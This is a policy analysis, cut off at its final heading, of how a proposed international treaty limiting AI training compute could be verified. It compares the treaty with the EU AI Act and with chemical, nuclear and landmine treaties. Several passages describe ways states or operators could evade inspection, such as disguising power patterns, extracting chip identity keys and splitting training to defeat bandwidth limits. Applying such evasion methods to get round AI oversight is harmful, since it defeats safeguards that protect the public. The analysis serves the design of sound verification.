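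If the limit stayed at 16 chips, it would allow more work each year. Work that takes those chips two years today would take about eight months after one year of progress and less than three months after two. Lowering the FLOP limits would prohibit smaller runs, but it would not help inspectors find them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous work requires less compute, detecting hidden chips is likely to fail first, because chips already monitored would stay monitored.

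The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to annual gains of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. After two years, a limit giving equal protection would be about 5 chips at the slowest rate in that range and just over half a chip at the fastest.

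The data end before reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, became widespread, so the rate is an unreliable guide to 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in 2026, do not specify a pace. They also point to better hardware and to training methods that need less communication between chips. Both would make any given amount of computation easier to hide, even if algorithms stopped improving.

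An average rate can also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. After a comparable discovery, about 2 chips could do the work of 16, and inspectors would not have years to prepare.

The MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient algorithms and chips to slow this erosion. Its list of approved techniques also helps, because if developers may use only known methods for runs above 10²² FLOP, a given number of operations should keep producing roughly the same level of capability. How well this would work depends on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part of the draft to verify because a new algorithm can spread as a few pages of text.

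### A presumption that a developer can rebut

The European Union's AI Act already uses a computing threshold in binding law. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

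The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider can argue in that notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The arguments must be well substantiated. If the Commission finds them insufficient, the classification and its duties still apply.

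This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the model best. Unlike Article II of the MIRI draft, it also gives the company a way to meet that burden. If the classification is wrong, the company faces only expense and paperwork.

The European Commission can classify a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, so staying just under the threshold doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid scrutiny. Dividing training into several runs shouldn't keep a model under the threshold either, because Article 51 counts the cumulative computation used for training.

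### Who can change the number

If a threshold becomes less meaningful each year, someone needs the power to revise it. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to the annexes takes effect if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. Under the small quantities protocol, by contrast, a state keeps its old terms unless it acts to change them.

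Miotti's treaty acknowledges that its thresholds are "imperfect proxies" and that dangerous systems will need less computation over time. It leaves any revision to the annual review and the future agency, but gives no voting rule for revising the thresholds or for lifting the ban.

The MIRI draft has a faster procedure for emergencies. Under Article III.4(d), the Technical Body's Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. At first, either the United States or China could block that approval.

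A thirty-day change could stop a run already under way, but it would be much less useful against a permanent improvement in algorithms. Suppose the Director-General cut the cluster limit from 16 chips to 2 after a discovery on the scale of the transformer. If China approved and the United States did not, the limit would return to 16 on the thirty-first day, although the discovery would still exist.

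The text also leaves open whether the Director-General could renew the change for another thirty days. Another clause gives each Council member a veto over the Technical Body's decisions, but it is unclear whether a member could use that veto to cancel the change immediately.

Drafters have to decide how many states it takes to block an emergency change. A version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps the thirty-day period but has a fifteen-member council decide by majority if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. Under this version, no single state could end an emergency change. The United States and China might be less willing to accept this, because other states could outvote them on the limits for their own industries.

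Scher and colleagues are right that the consensus rule protects against pressure to relax the limits, but it also obstructs any tightening. An unchanged limit becomes more permissive as efficiency improves. Drafters could reverse the default by having the limits fall on a fixed schedule unless the Council agreed to hold them steady. A state that wanted looser limits would then have to win the other's consent. The schedule might be too strict if progress slowed, but the Council could correct that later.

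### Is computation a good measure of danger?

Computation is a crude measure of what a model can do, because two developers can use the same number of operations and get very different results, depending on their data and methods. Scher and colleagues agree, and would rather limit capabilities directly. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so rules based on tested capabilities take effect only once there is a model to test. A developer can estimate the computation in advance, however, and inspectors can check the chips.

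An AI agreement could partly remedy this by giving more weight to operations that use more efficient methods. The nuclear small quantities protocol similarly doesn't treat every kilogram of uranium alike. But the weights would be hard to agree on, and developers would have a reason to dispute them. The approved list of techniques has a similar effect and requires less calculation.

A threshold also covers harmless work. A large model for medical research could exceed it without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. Exceptions and rebuttals can deal with such cases, but they give someone the discretion that a simple number was meant to avoid. Covering harmless work matters less when the threshold triggers a report than when it triggers a ban, since an unnecessary report does little harm.

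A model can improve after its training ends, which is more troubling. Some models answer better when they use more computation on each question, and a new way of prompting an old model can have a similar effect. Neither counts towards the MIRI draft's training limits, because neither changes the model's parameters. Scher and colleagues would have the Technical Body test models for such gains and adjust the thresholds. Testing might give useful warning about future models, but a lower training limit would not affect models people had already downloaded.

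Compute thresholds are weakest for AI that doesn't need many chips. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would not be robust if a different approach to AI succeeded with far less computation. They would also restrict research into such approaches, but inspectors could not use limits on FLOP or chips to locate that research.

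## Destruction as the default in weapons treaties

Some weapons treaties set the threshold at zero, so their drafters had to decide what to do with existing weapons, launchers and factories. A state can destroy these items, convert them to a permitted use or keep them under monitoring. The choice largely determines the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach the forbidden result once it starts breaking the agreement. An army could put a stored weapon back into service within days, while converting a factory back might take months. A state that had destroyed both would have to rebuild them.

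Destruction also saves work for inspectors, who have to monitor a stored weapon for as long as it exists but can leave once they have seen it destroyed. This matters when funding falls short. In November 2026 the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, asked all its divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December because member states had not paid about a quarter of the year's budget (TASS, *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*). Such a pause could weaken the monitoring of anything a state has kept, but it would not undo destruction that inspectors have already witnessed.

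### How the Chemical Weapons Convention proves destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Under Article IV, a member that possesses chemical weapons must destroy them. Possession alone triggers this duty, without any accusation, vote or finding. The possessor also pays for the destruction and normally for its verification.

The state first submits a declaration with the coordinates of every storage site, a map of the bunkers and an inventory listing each type of munition, its calibre, the quantity and the weight of chemical inside. By then it must have stopped moving weapons out of storage, except to destroy them. Inspectors check the inventory, attach seals and tags, and choose which items to sample. The state and the inspectors then have an agreed starting count, which did not exist when Iraq destroyed its weapons without inspectors in 1991.

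The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines destruction as converting the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making weapons, and making the munitions permanently unusable. Each state chooses its own method, but it may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.

The state must notify the inspectors at least four hours before a shipment leaves storage. The inspectors check the inventory when it arrives at the destruction plant and have access to the plant throughout the destruction. They can follow the process, in person and with their own instruments on site, from the delivery of the shells to the chemical end product and the mutilation of the metal parts. After each period of work, the OPCW's staff confirm the amount the state reports destroying. The proof consists of many small observations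 about particular shells, so an honest state can readily provide it, but it covers only the shells on the list.

### Deadlines that slipped

For the most dangerous weapons, the annex required states to destroy 1% within three years of April 1997, 20% within five, 45% within seven and everything within ten. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes, almost all in this category, so it had to destroy 400 tonnes by April 2000, 8,000 by 2002 and 18,000 by 2004. The slow start gave states time to test their destruction plants and meant that no state had to disarm far ahead of its rivals. But it also left more than half the work, about 22,000 tonnes in Russia's case, for the last three years, when a state that had fallen behind had the least time to catch up.

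A state could apply within the first nine years to extend the ten-year deadline. The Conference of the States Parties, which included all members, decided on the recommendation of the 41-state Executive Council. Extensions had to be as short as possible and could not run past the fifteen-year mark, 29 April 2012.

South Korea and India received extensions and finished destroying their chemical weapons in 2008 and 2009, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). Albania never asked for an extension, but announced two days before its April 2007 deadline that it would be late, and finished that July. Russia and the United States took the full five extra years, but by the end of 2011 Russia had destroyed only 60% of its stock and the United States 90%. Libya had stopped work in February 2011 when a heating unit broke down,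 and sanctions and civil war then delayed the repair.

The Convention had no provision for a state that missed the final deadline but was still destroying its weapons under inspection. Members could have amended the deadline or used Article XII, which allows the Conference to suspend a state's rights. The Executive Council did not think Article XII was a viable option. In December 2011 the Conference instead used its general power to decide any question under the Convention, and let the three states continue with extra reporting. Iran objected that the decision did not recognise any non-compliance and set no firm new time limit.

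Iran was right about the text, but the Conference probably chose well. Inspectors could see the declared stocks shrinking, and a formal finding of violation would not have made the plants work faster. Still, the fixed deadline proved negotiable for the two states with the largest stockpiles. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last one on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, more than eleven years after the final deadline. Inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes since 1997 (OPCW, 2023).

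### Factories and the exception for conversion

A plant that made nerve agent could make medicine or fertiliser instead, so a state has more reason to keep it than to keep a chemical shell. The Chemical Weapons Convention still requires the state, by default, to close the plant within 90 days and later destroy its equipment and buildings. The state can request permission to convert the plant to civilian use, but only in cases of compelling need.

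The rules are in a separate part of the annex, *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. The state must justify its request in detail, and inspectors visit the plant within 90 days. If any member objects, the states concerned consult for up to another 90 days before the Conference decides. Meanwhile, a plant that was already in civilian use may go on operating only if its owner certifies that it has made the specialised weapons equipment inactive and isn't using it; otherwise, all activity must stop at once.

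Even when a request to keep a plant succeeds, the owner must destroy the specialised equipment and remove the features that distinguish the buildings from those of an ordinary chemical works. The owner also may not handle the Convention's Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals there. Inspectors can enter at any time for ten years, after which the Executive Council decides what further monitoring to require.

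The annex also sets a default for deadlocks over verification. If the Executive Council and the state can't agree on how to verify the destruction or conversion of a plant, inspectors stay on site and instruments monitor the plant continuously. A state that wants lighter verification therefore gains nothing by refusing to agree.

Some states temporarily turned their production plants into destruction plants. The annex allowed this only if restarting weapons production there would take at least as long as at a plant that had been closed. It set no minimum number of days for this breakout time.

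According to the United Nations, fourteen states declared 97 production facilities and had destroyed or converted all of them by the end of 2018. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23, almost a quarter, under the exception. Seven of the converted plants were still being monitored when NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, published its account. The total grew in June 2026, when Syria declared another facility.

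### Missiles, launchers and factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two states had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991. Crews burned the missiles' rocket stages or blew them up while inspectors from the other side watched. For the first six months, each state could also destroy up to 100 of its longer-range missiles by launching them. Crews cut the launching equipment and part of the chassis off the vehicles that carried the missiles, and each state could then use the rest of the vehicle for other purposes.

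Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove and keep the guidance system and the nuclear warhead device, the most dangerous component. The treaty eliminated a means of delivery, which inspectors could identify and measure without learning how the warhead worked.

A ban on missiles also has to prevent the production of new ones. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. The INF Treaty therefore let American inspectors watch the factory's gates for up to thirteen years, until May 2001. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and could X-ray missile canisters leaving the plant. Soviet inspectors did similar work outside a rocket plant in Magna, Utah.

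Gate monitoring worked well for a narrow purpose, but it covered only one kind of factory. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile exceeded the range limit. A different company, Novator, had developed the missile, so inspectors at the gates of Votkinsk would probably not have seen it even if their thirteen-year mandate had not expired. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

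The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 let both states keep up to 1,600 long-range nuclear missiles and bombers each. A launcher counted toward this limit until its owner eliminated it by an agreed procedure, because an owner who only removed the missile could put it back. The owner had to excavate or blast a missile silo to a depth of several metres and leave the hole open for 90 days so that the other state's satellites could photograph it. American crews cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for the same reason.

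START put the burden of proof on the owner, and the penalty for not meeting it was mild, with an empty silo using up part of the state's allowance. As a result, the official count could be far from the real number. In July 2009 the United States had about 5,900 warheads under START's rules but had deployed fewer than half that many, partly because emptied launchers still counted and partly because the rules assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. This error is fairly safe for an arms limit because it overstates what a state has.

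INF inspectors had to watch missiles burn because little was left to examine afterwards. START could rely more on satellites because a demolished silo stays where it is. START's rules for mobile missiles were closer to those of the INF Treaty, and American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under those rules until START expired in December 2009.

### Disarm first or join first

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans nuclear weapons completely. No nuclear-armed state has joined, but Article 4 sets out two ways for one to join.

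The state can disarm before the treaty binds it, by destroying its weapons and either destroying or irreversibly converting its weapons programme's facilities. An international authority then verifies that the programme has been permanently eliminated. The state must also accept IAEA safeguards that cover both declared and undeclared nuclear material.

A nuclear-armed state can also join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons while it still has weapons. It must take them off operational status immediately, submit a plan within 60 days and destroy them on a legally binding schedule. At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the treaty's members set a limit of ten years, with a possible extension of up to five, the same periods as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

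If a state joins the treaty before it disarms, the evidence should be better, because inspectors can count its warheads and follow each one until the state dismantles it. But the state has to let outsiders near working nuclear weapons, whose design is among its most valuable secrets. If it disarms first, it avoids that exposure, but inspectors have to reconstruct what happened from records and leftover material.

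South Africa shows that such a reconstruction can succeed. It secretly dismantled its six nuclear bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the bombs only in 1993. Inspectors compared its records of uranium production with the material it still had and found no sign that any was missing. However, the government wanted the inspectors to succeed and gave them wide access, which a more reluctant state might not do.

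Article 4 does not name the authority that would verify disarmament. The members have to designate one, and they still had not done so at their third meeting, in March 2025. The gap does little harm while no nuclear-armed state wants to join, but a government considering it could not find out who would inspect its weapons or how much the inspectors would see.

### Landmines without routine inspection

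The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 requires each member to destroy its stock of anti-personnel mines within four years, except for a small number it may keep for training. Members report on their stocks every year, but there are no routine inspections. If members doubt a state's compliance, they can ask it for an explanation and vote to send a fact-finding mission.

Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines under these rules. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by many years, which was public knowledge because both reported it. Self-reporting would not necessarily reveal a hidden stockpile, but states could accept that risk because a few thousand hidden mines would rarely change the balance between two armies. In the earlier calculation, this means the loss from a missed violation was small and costly inspections were hard to justify, though the same reasoning would not apply to nuclear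 warheads.

### Where the conditions for destruction failed

Destruction works best when inspectors can count the objects, civilians have little use for them, and states agree on what should remain. Chemical shells met all three conditions fairly well, but each condition has failed in some cases.

Syria's declaration is the clearest example of an incomplete count. In 2013 Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). It had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW later received information about more than 100 others (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In May 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these other sites (AP, 2026).

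The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that August, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014 (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*). The bombs were empty, and 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration were still open, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The agreed procedures had worked for the chemicals Syria declared, but they gave inspectors no way to find the rest. Finding those without the government's consent would have required a challenge inspection.

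Buried weapons are hard to count even when nobody is hiding them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state leave in place chemical weapons it buried on its territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. But it requires Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China. Chinese diplomats say Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss the next, in 2027 (Global Times, *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons*). They also want Japan to give better information on where the weapons are.

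Chlorine does not meet the condition of having little civilian use, because industry needs it in large quantities. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans its use as a weapon but cannot require states to destroy it. Assad's forces used chlorine as well as sarin, and they could still have carried out the chlorine attacks if Syria had declared and destroyed every chemical shell it had.

An agreed end state can fail because a state secretly keeps or remakes what it promised to give up. Britain, in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026), accuses Russia of using the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018, less than a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stock. Russia denies the accusation. Such an attack needs only a tiny amount, so destroying 40,000 tonnes is weak evidence that a state no longer has enough for one.

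States can also withdraw from a treaty openly. Finland finished destroying more than a million landmines in 2015, then left the Mine Ban Treaty in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia. Poland and the three Baltic states left at about the same time. Finland now has to replace the mines it destroyed, which will take time and money, but it still knows how to use them.

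## AI chips: monitored, switched off or destroyed

AI chips are easy to count once inspectors have found them, but hard to ban because they have so many civilian uses. A chip that runs a customer service chatbot could later train a forbidden model. The MIRI draft lets states keep their chips as long as inspectors can tell what the chips are doing.

### What the MIRI draft requires

Under Article VII.1, states accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters, meaning those above the 16-chip limit. The Coalition Technical Body chooses the methods, which may include inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and features inside the chips. To make verification easier, Article V has states gather their chips into a manageable number of sites and try to keep them apart from ordinary computers.

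If the Technical Body finds that its methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" against prohibited use, Article VII.3 requires the operator to power off the hardware. Inspectors or approved instruments must then continually check that it stays off. The Technical Body doesn't need evidence of a violation to make this finding.

Article VI.2 requires a factory to stop making AI chips if tracking there is not feasible or not yet in place. The factory may resume only when the Technical Body declares the monitoring acceptable.

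Under Article V.7, surplus and retired chips, like broken ones, count as working until the Technical Body has certified their destruction. Their owner may not destroy them without oversight or sell the parts without permission. Without these rules, an operator could report 500 chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site.

These rules have different effects if the Technical Body does nothing. A retired chip still counts as working and an unmonitored factory stays shut, but a data centre keeps running, because Article VII.3 takes effect only after the Technical Body has made its assessment, and the article sets no deadline for this. Monitored operation is therefore the default for data centres, and switching them off requires a trigger. The United States or China could apparently veto an order to switch off a data centre on its own territory.

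Article VII.1 also mentions remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips if it can't verify compliance. Either founding member could protect its own chips from this too. The version of *Article VII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same power-off rule but doesn't mention remote deactivation. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any device that both checks and enforces compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. This would protect states against abuse but slow an emergency shutdown.

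### Why keep the chips at all?

Scher and colleagues see two main ways to prevent large-scale training. States can make sure nobody has the hardware, or they can let people keep it and monitor how they use it. They prefer monitoring because existing AI services are valuable and a state that can keep using its chips has a reason to join an agreement.

They also give the main counterargument, that destruction would greatly lengthen breakout time. If states decommissioned their chips and the supply chain behind them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, and other states would probably notice. A violator that still had its chips could start at once. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, could perform 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MIRI draft's training limit, in about four months. Nobody knows whether that much computation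 would be enough to produce superintelligence, but other states would have months to respond instead of years.

Switching chips off does little to lengthen breakout time, since their owner can switch them on again. Its advantage is that inspectors can check whether a data centre has power much more easily than they can check what a running one is computing.

Production limits could lengthen breakout time more gradually. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the world's stock would shrink if factories stopped making them. Some chips are probably retired because they are obsolete, though, and owners would keep old chips longer if they couldn't buy new ones. The draft wouldn't stop production, but Article VI.7 lets the Executive Council cap it annually so that states can replace ageing chips without stockpiling.

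Scher and colleagues concede that they may not have struck the best balance. Their choice rests on optimism about strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement. If inspectors can't tell permitted from forbidden use, most of the chips would be switched off anyway under Article VII.3. States would then lose the benefits of AI without gaining the longer breakout time that destroying the chips would provide.

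### Checking where the chips are

The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds security cameras focused on the chips and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves, much like the gate monitoring at Votkinsk. These measures let inspectors confirm that the declared chips are present and that nobody has removed them.

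Chips could also report their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Several servers can narrow the area down, though the result is still fairly rough. That may suit a state that doesn't want to reveal exactly where its data centres are.

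The chip uses a secret digital key to prove its identity in this exchange. If the chip's owner extracts the key, another computer can answer in its place while the chip works somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think these location checks would take two to four years to develop, and they are unsure whether existing chips protect their keys well enough.

Neither method finds a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. But the two conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

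### Checking what the chips are doing

Training is hard to distinguish from inference (the ordinary use of a finished model) because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. But inspectors don't have to identify every operation. An operator can show what its chips did most of the time, so that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

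**Inspectors with access to the code** can read the programs on the chips and see whether they train a model. This needs little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access can often make up for immature tools. But the code and the model are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and perhaps a government's too. Inspectors also have to be sure that the chips are running the code they were shown.

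**Power and network measurements.** Meters outside the chips can record how much electricity the chips use and how much data they exchange. Training and inference tend to produce different patterns, so the readings can help tell them apart without exposing the model. But a determined state could disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart suggest that making training about 20% slower might be enough to do this, a slowdown that a government could easily accept.

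They propose having an inspector read the code once and record the data centre's power use while it runs an approved model. After that, inspectors would only have to check that new power readings match the recorded ones. The operator would have to show its code again whenever it made a major change to its models or software.

Small errors matter when inspectors use power readings to estimate a site's total computing. If the estimate for a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is 10% too low, the work of 1,000 chips could go unnoticed, and those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Designing suitable sensors and predicting how much power a given job should use are still open problems, according to Baker and colleagues.

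**Bandwidth limits.** When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large updates to its parameters. Chips answering text questions can work in small groups that send each other very little. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

In a hypothetical example, each pod can send 10 megabytes per second to the outside. Producing 100,000 pieces of text per second, at 4 bytes each, would use only 0.4 megabytes per second. But one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, would be 200 gigabytes and take more than five and a half hours to send. A training run with 10,000 such exchanges would last over six years.

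Inspectors can check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code, and operators could install the limits with only minor changes to existing technology. But strict limits might prevent honest operators from running services that handle images or video.

Bandwidth limits could fail if developers learn to train with fewer exchanges. If the run in the example needed 1/500 as many exchanges, sending the data would take less than five days in total. The limits also don't stop training inside a pod. Under the earlier assumptions, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about three months. Scher and Thiergart designed the method to prevent very large training runs, so an agreement with limits as low as the MIRI draft's would need smaller pods or additional checks.

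**Re-running declared work.** An operator can keep a detailed record of each job, including the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen segments on other computers and check whether the results match. If 5% of the segments are false, repeating 60 of them gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided that a repeat always exposes a false segment. Baker and colleagues consider meeting that condition an unsolved problem, because an operator might design data and code to fool the test.

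Re-running takes much less computing than the original job, but it needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model. It also can't reveal a job that the operator left out of the records. To find one, inspectors must compare the declared work with the site's total, and the two may differ even if the operator is honest. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a job recorded as 10²⁵ FLOP might take 1.5 × 10²⁵, according to Scher and Thiergart. The difference of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is five times the MIRI draft's training limit.

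**Mechanisms in or beside the chips.** A chip could run only approved system software, keep a protected log of its work, or stop unless a regulator renewed its licence. This would give inspectors a more detailed view than any other method, but they would have to trust the chip's design and manufacture, which is hard when a rival state's companies may have made it. Chip makers such as NVIDIA already sell some of these security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions. Operators might have to replace insecure chips.

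A quicker option is to put a secure processor next to each existing chip and enclose both in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

Scher and colleagues are a little more cautious about chip mechanisms in general. Drawing on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, they expect development to take two to five years if the mechanisms must withstand states that might secretly cheat. Retrofitting could take another one or two years. Until then, they would rely on continuous on-site monitoring or keep the chips switched off.

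Scher and Thiergart's estimates in 2024 for the main methods were as follows:

| Method | Feasibility | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Unplugging a data centre | High | Under 1 year |
| Bandwidth limits between pods | High | Under 1 year |
| Matching power and network readings to approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
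| Secure processors in or beside chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

These are rough estimates of how long the work would take once somebody starts it. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still left the implementation details and cost reductions to future work.

### Six layers of verification

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle be enough to verify an agreement by itself. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

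Each layer has to cover both declared and undeclared computing, and a violator needs to defeat only the weakest of its checks. Excellent chip security therefore does little against a secret data centre full of older chips.

The layers based on people need the least new technology and could start soonest. Their effectiveness is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A hidden project with thousands of staff would probably leak eventually, but one with twenty carefully chosen engineers might not.

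### Why the technical reports disagree

The reports give different impressions of whether monitored use could work soon. Harack and colleagues consider it possible only after years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, although most of the methods still need years of research. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but warn that states could probably get around the technical layers until research is much further along. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring, backed by the power-off rule, to be enough at declared sites.

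Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about secrecy. Koopmanschap and Barten follow the MIRI draft in giving inspectors continuing physical access. Harack and colleagues plan for secret military sites, where inspectors can't simply read the code. For one scheme they propose, states would first have to build special verification hardware for data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where inspectors could test secret material without seeing it.

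If developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, as Harack and colleagues assume, slow connections offer much less protection. Scher and Thiergart treat such training as a serious threat to bandwidth limits, but still consider the limits among the best options if states need verification soon.

Another cause is the size of the violation that inspectors have to catch. Baker and colleagues focus on computing that would occupy thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations in two months, ten times the MIRI draft's training limit. Sensors could therefore meet Baker and colleagues' requirements and still miss a run that the MIRI draft prohibits.

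Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic partly because they count a shutdown as a success. If monitoring leaves doubt, inspectors can have the operator cut the power to the whole site, which does prevent violations there. But this shows only that inspectors can stop declared chips, and that was not the hard part. The analysis also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which would probably decide whether a government agreed to the shutdown.

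The four reports do not independently confirm that verification can work. Aaron Scher co-wrote two of them as well as the MIRI draft, and Miles Brundage co-wrote two. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the MIRI draft's monitoring arrangements are technically sufficient, without testing them. Baker and colleagues' report is a working paper that had not been through formal peer review. Nobody has yet shown that the full combination of methods works against a state determined to cheat.

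For now, monitored use looks defensible at declared commercial data centres whose owners accept intrusive inspection. It looks much harder to defend at secret government sites, where inspectors would need tools that aren't yet reliable.

### A week without network sensors

Suppose a declared data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents runs existing chatbots, and the sensors that measure traffic between its chips fail for a week. Inspectors still have working cameras and power meters, but they don't have access to the code. Without the network readings, they can't tell whether the chips were exchanging the data that training requires.

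At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could perform:

10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is six times the MIRI draft's training limit and twice what DeepSeek-V3 took. The chips would pass the limit after about 28 hours.

Under a power-off default, the operator switches the chips off as soon as the sensors fail, and inspectors check the power supply, so no forbidden training takes place. The operator loses 1.68 million chip-hours, worth about $3.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, and its customers lose the service. The operator therefore has a good reason to keep spare sensors. The rival state loses nothing and might gain from the failure, which would give it a reason to delay the repair if its own technicians had to approve the new sensors. Drafters could reduce that incentive by making the Technical Body pay when its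 equipment is at fault.

Under a keep-running default, the operator and its customers lose nothing, and the other states bear the risk of a secret training run. Inspectors can examine the power readings afterwards, but the operator may have disguised the run. Even if the disguise made training 20% slower, the chips could still exceed the limit almost fivefold. Switching them off at the end of the week wouldn't help, because by then the operator could have copied the finished model elsewhere. The operator also has little reason to hurry the repair.

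If a false alarm costs $3.4 million, the earlier formula favours switching off at even a 1% chance of a violation when a missed violation would do more than about $330 million of harm. It is not obvious that one week's training could do that much harm. Anyone can already download gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a secret model of similar size might add little danger. The risk would be greater if the operator had better algorithms, or if the sensors failed every few months and the operator could continue the same run each time.

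The MIRI draft falls between the two defaults. The chips keep running until the Technical Body finds that it lacks sufficient assurance, and then they must stop. If the finding takes two days, the chips may already have passed the limit. Drafters could prevent this by requiring an automatic shutdown within, say, 12 hours of a sensor failure unless the Technical Body certifies that its other methods are good enough.

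A less disruptive rule would cut the fast connections between pods when the sensors fail, but leave the chips on. Article VII.4 already allows the Technical Body to restrict bandwidth, and inspectors could see whether the operator had unplugged the cables. A pod of 128 chips could perform at most about 8 × 10²² operations in a week, which is enough for an unreported training run but less than either of the draft's prohibited amounts. After nine days it could exceed the lower of the two, which applies to further training of existing models, so the sensors would need to be repaired before then. In the meantime, the operator could keep serving its text customers, though it might have to suspend services that need more bandwidth.

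## Inspections on request and who can block them

Cameras, meters and shutdown rules work at data centres that a state has declared. To look for undeclared ones, other states need access to sites that aren't on its register. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 both let any member request an inspection of a suspected violator, but they have opposite defaults for when the other members can't agree on whether to allow it.

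### Two voting defaults

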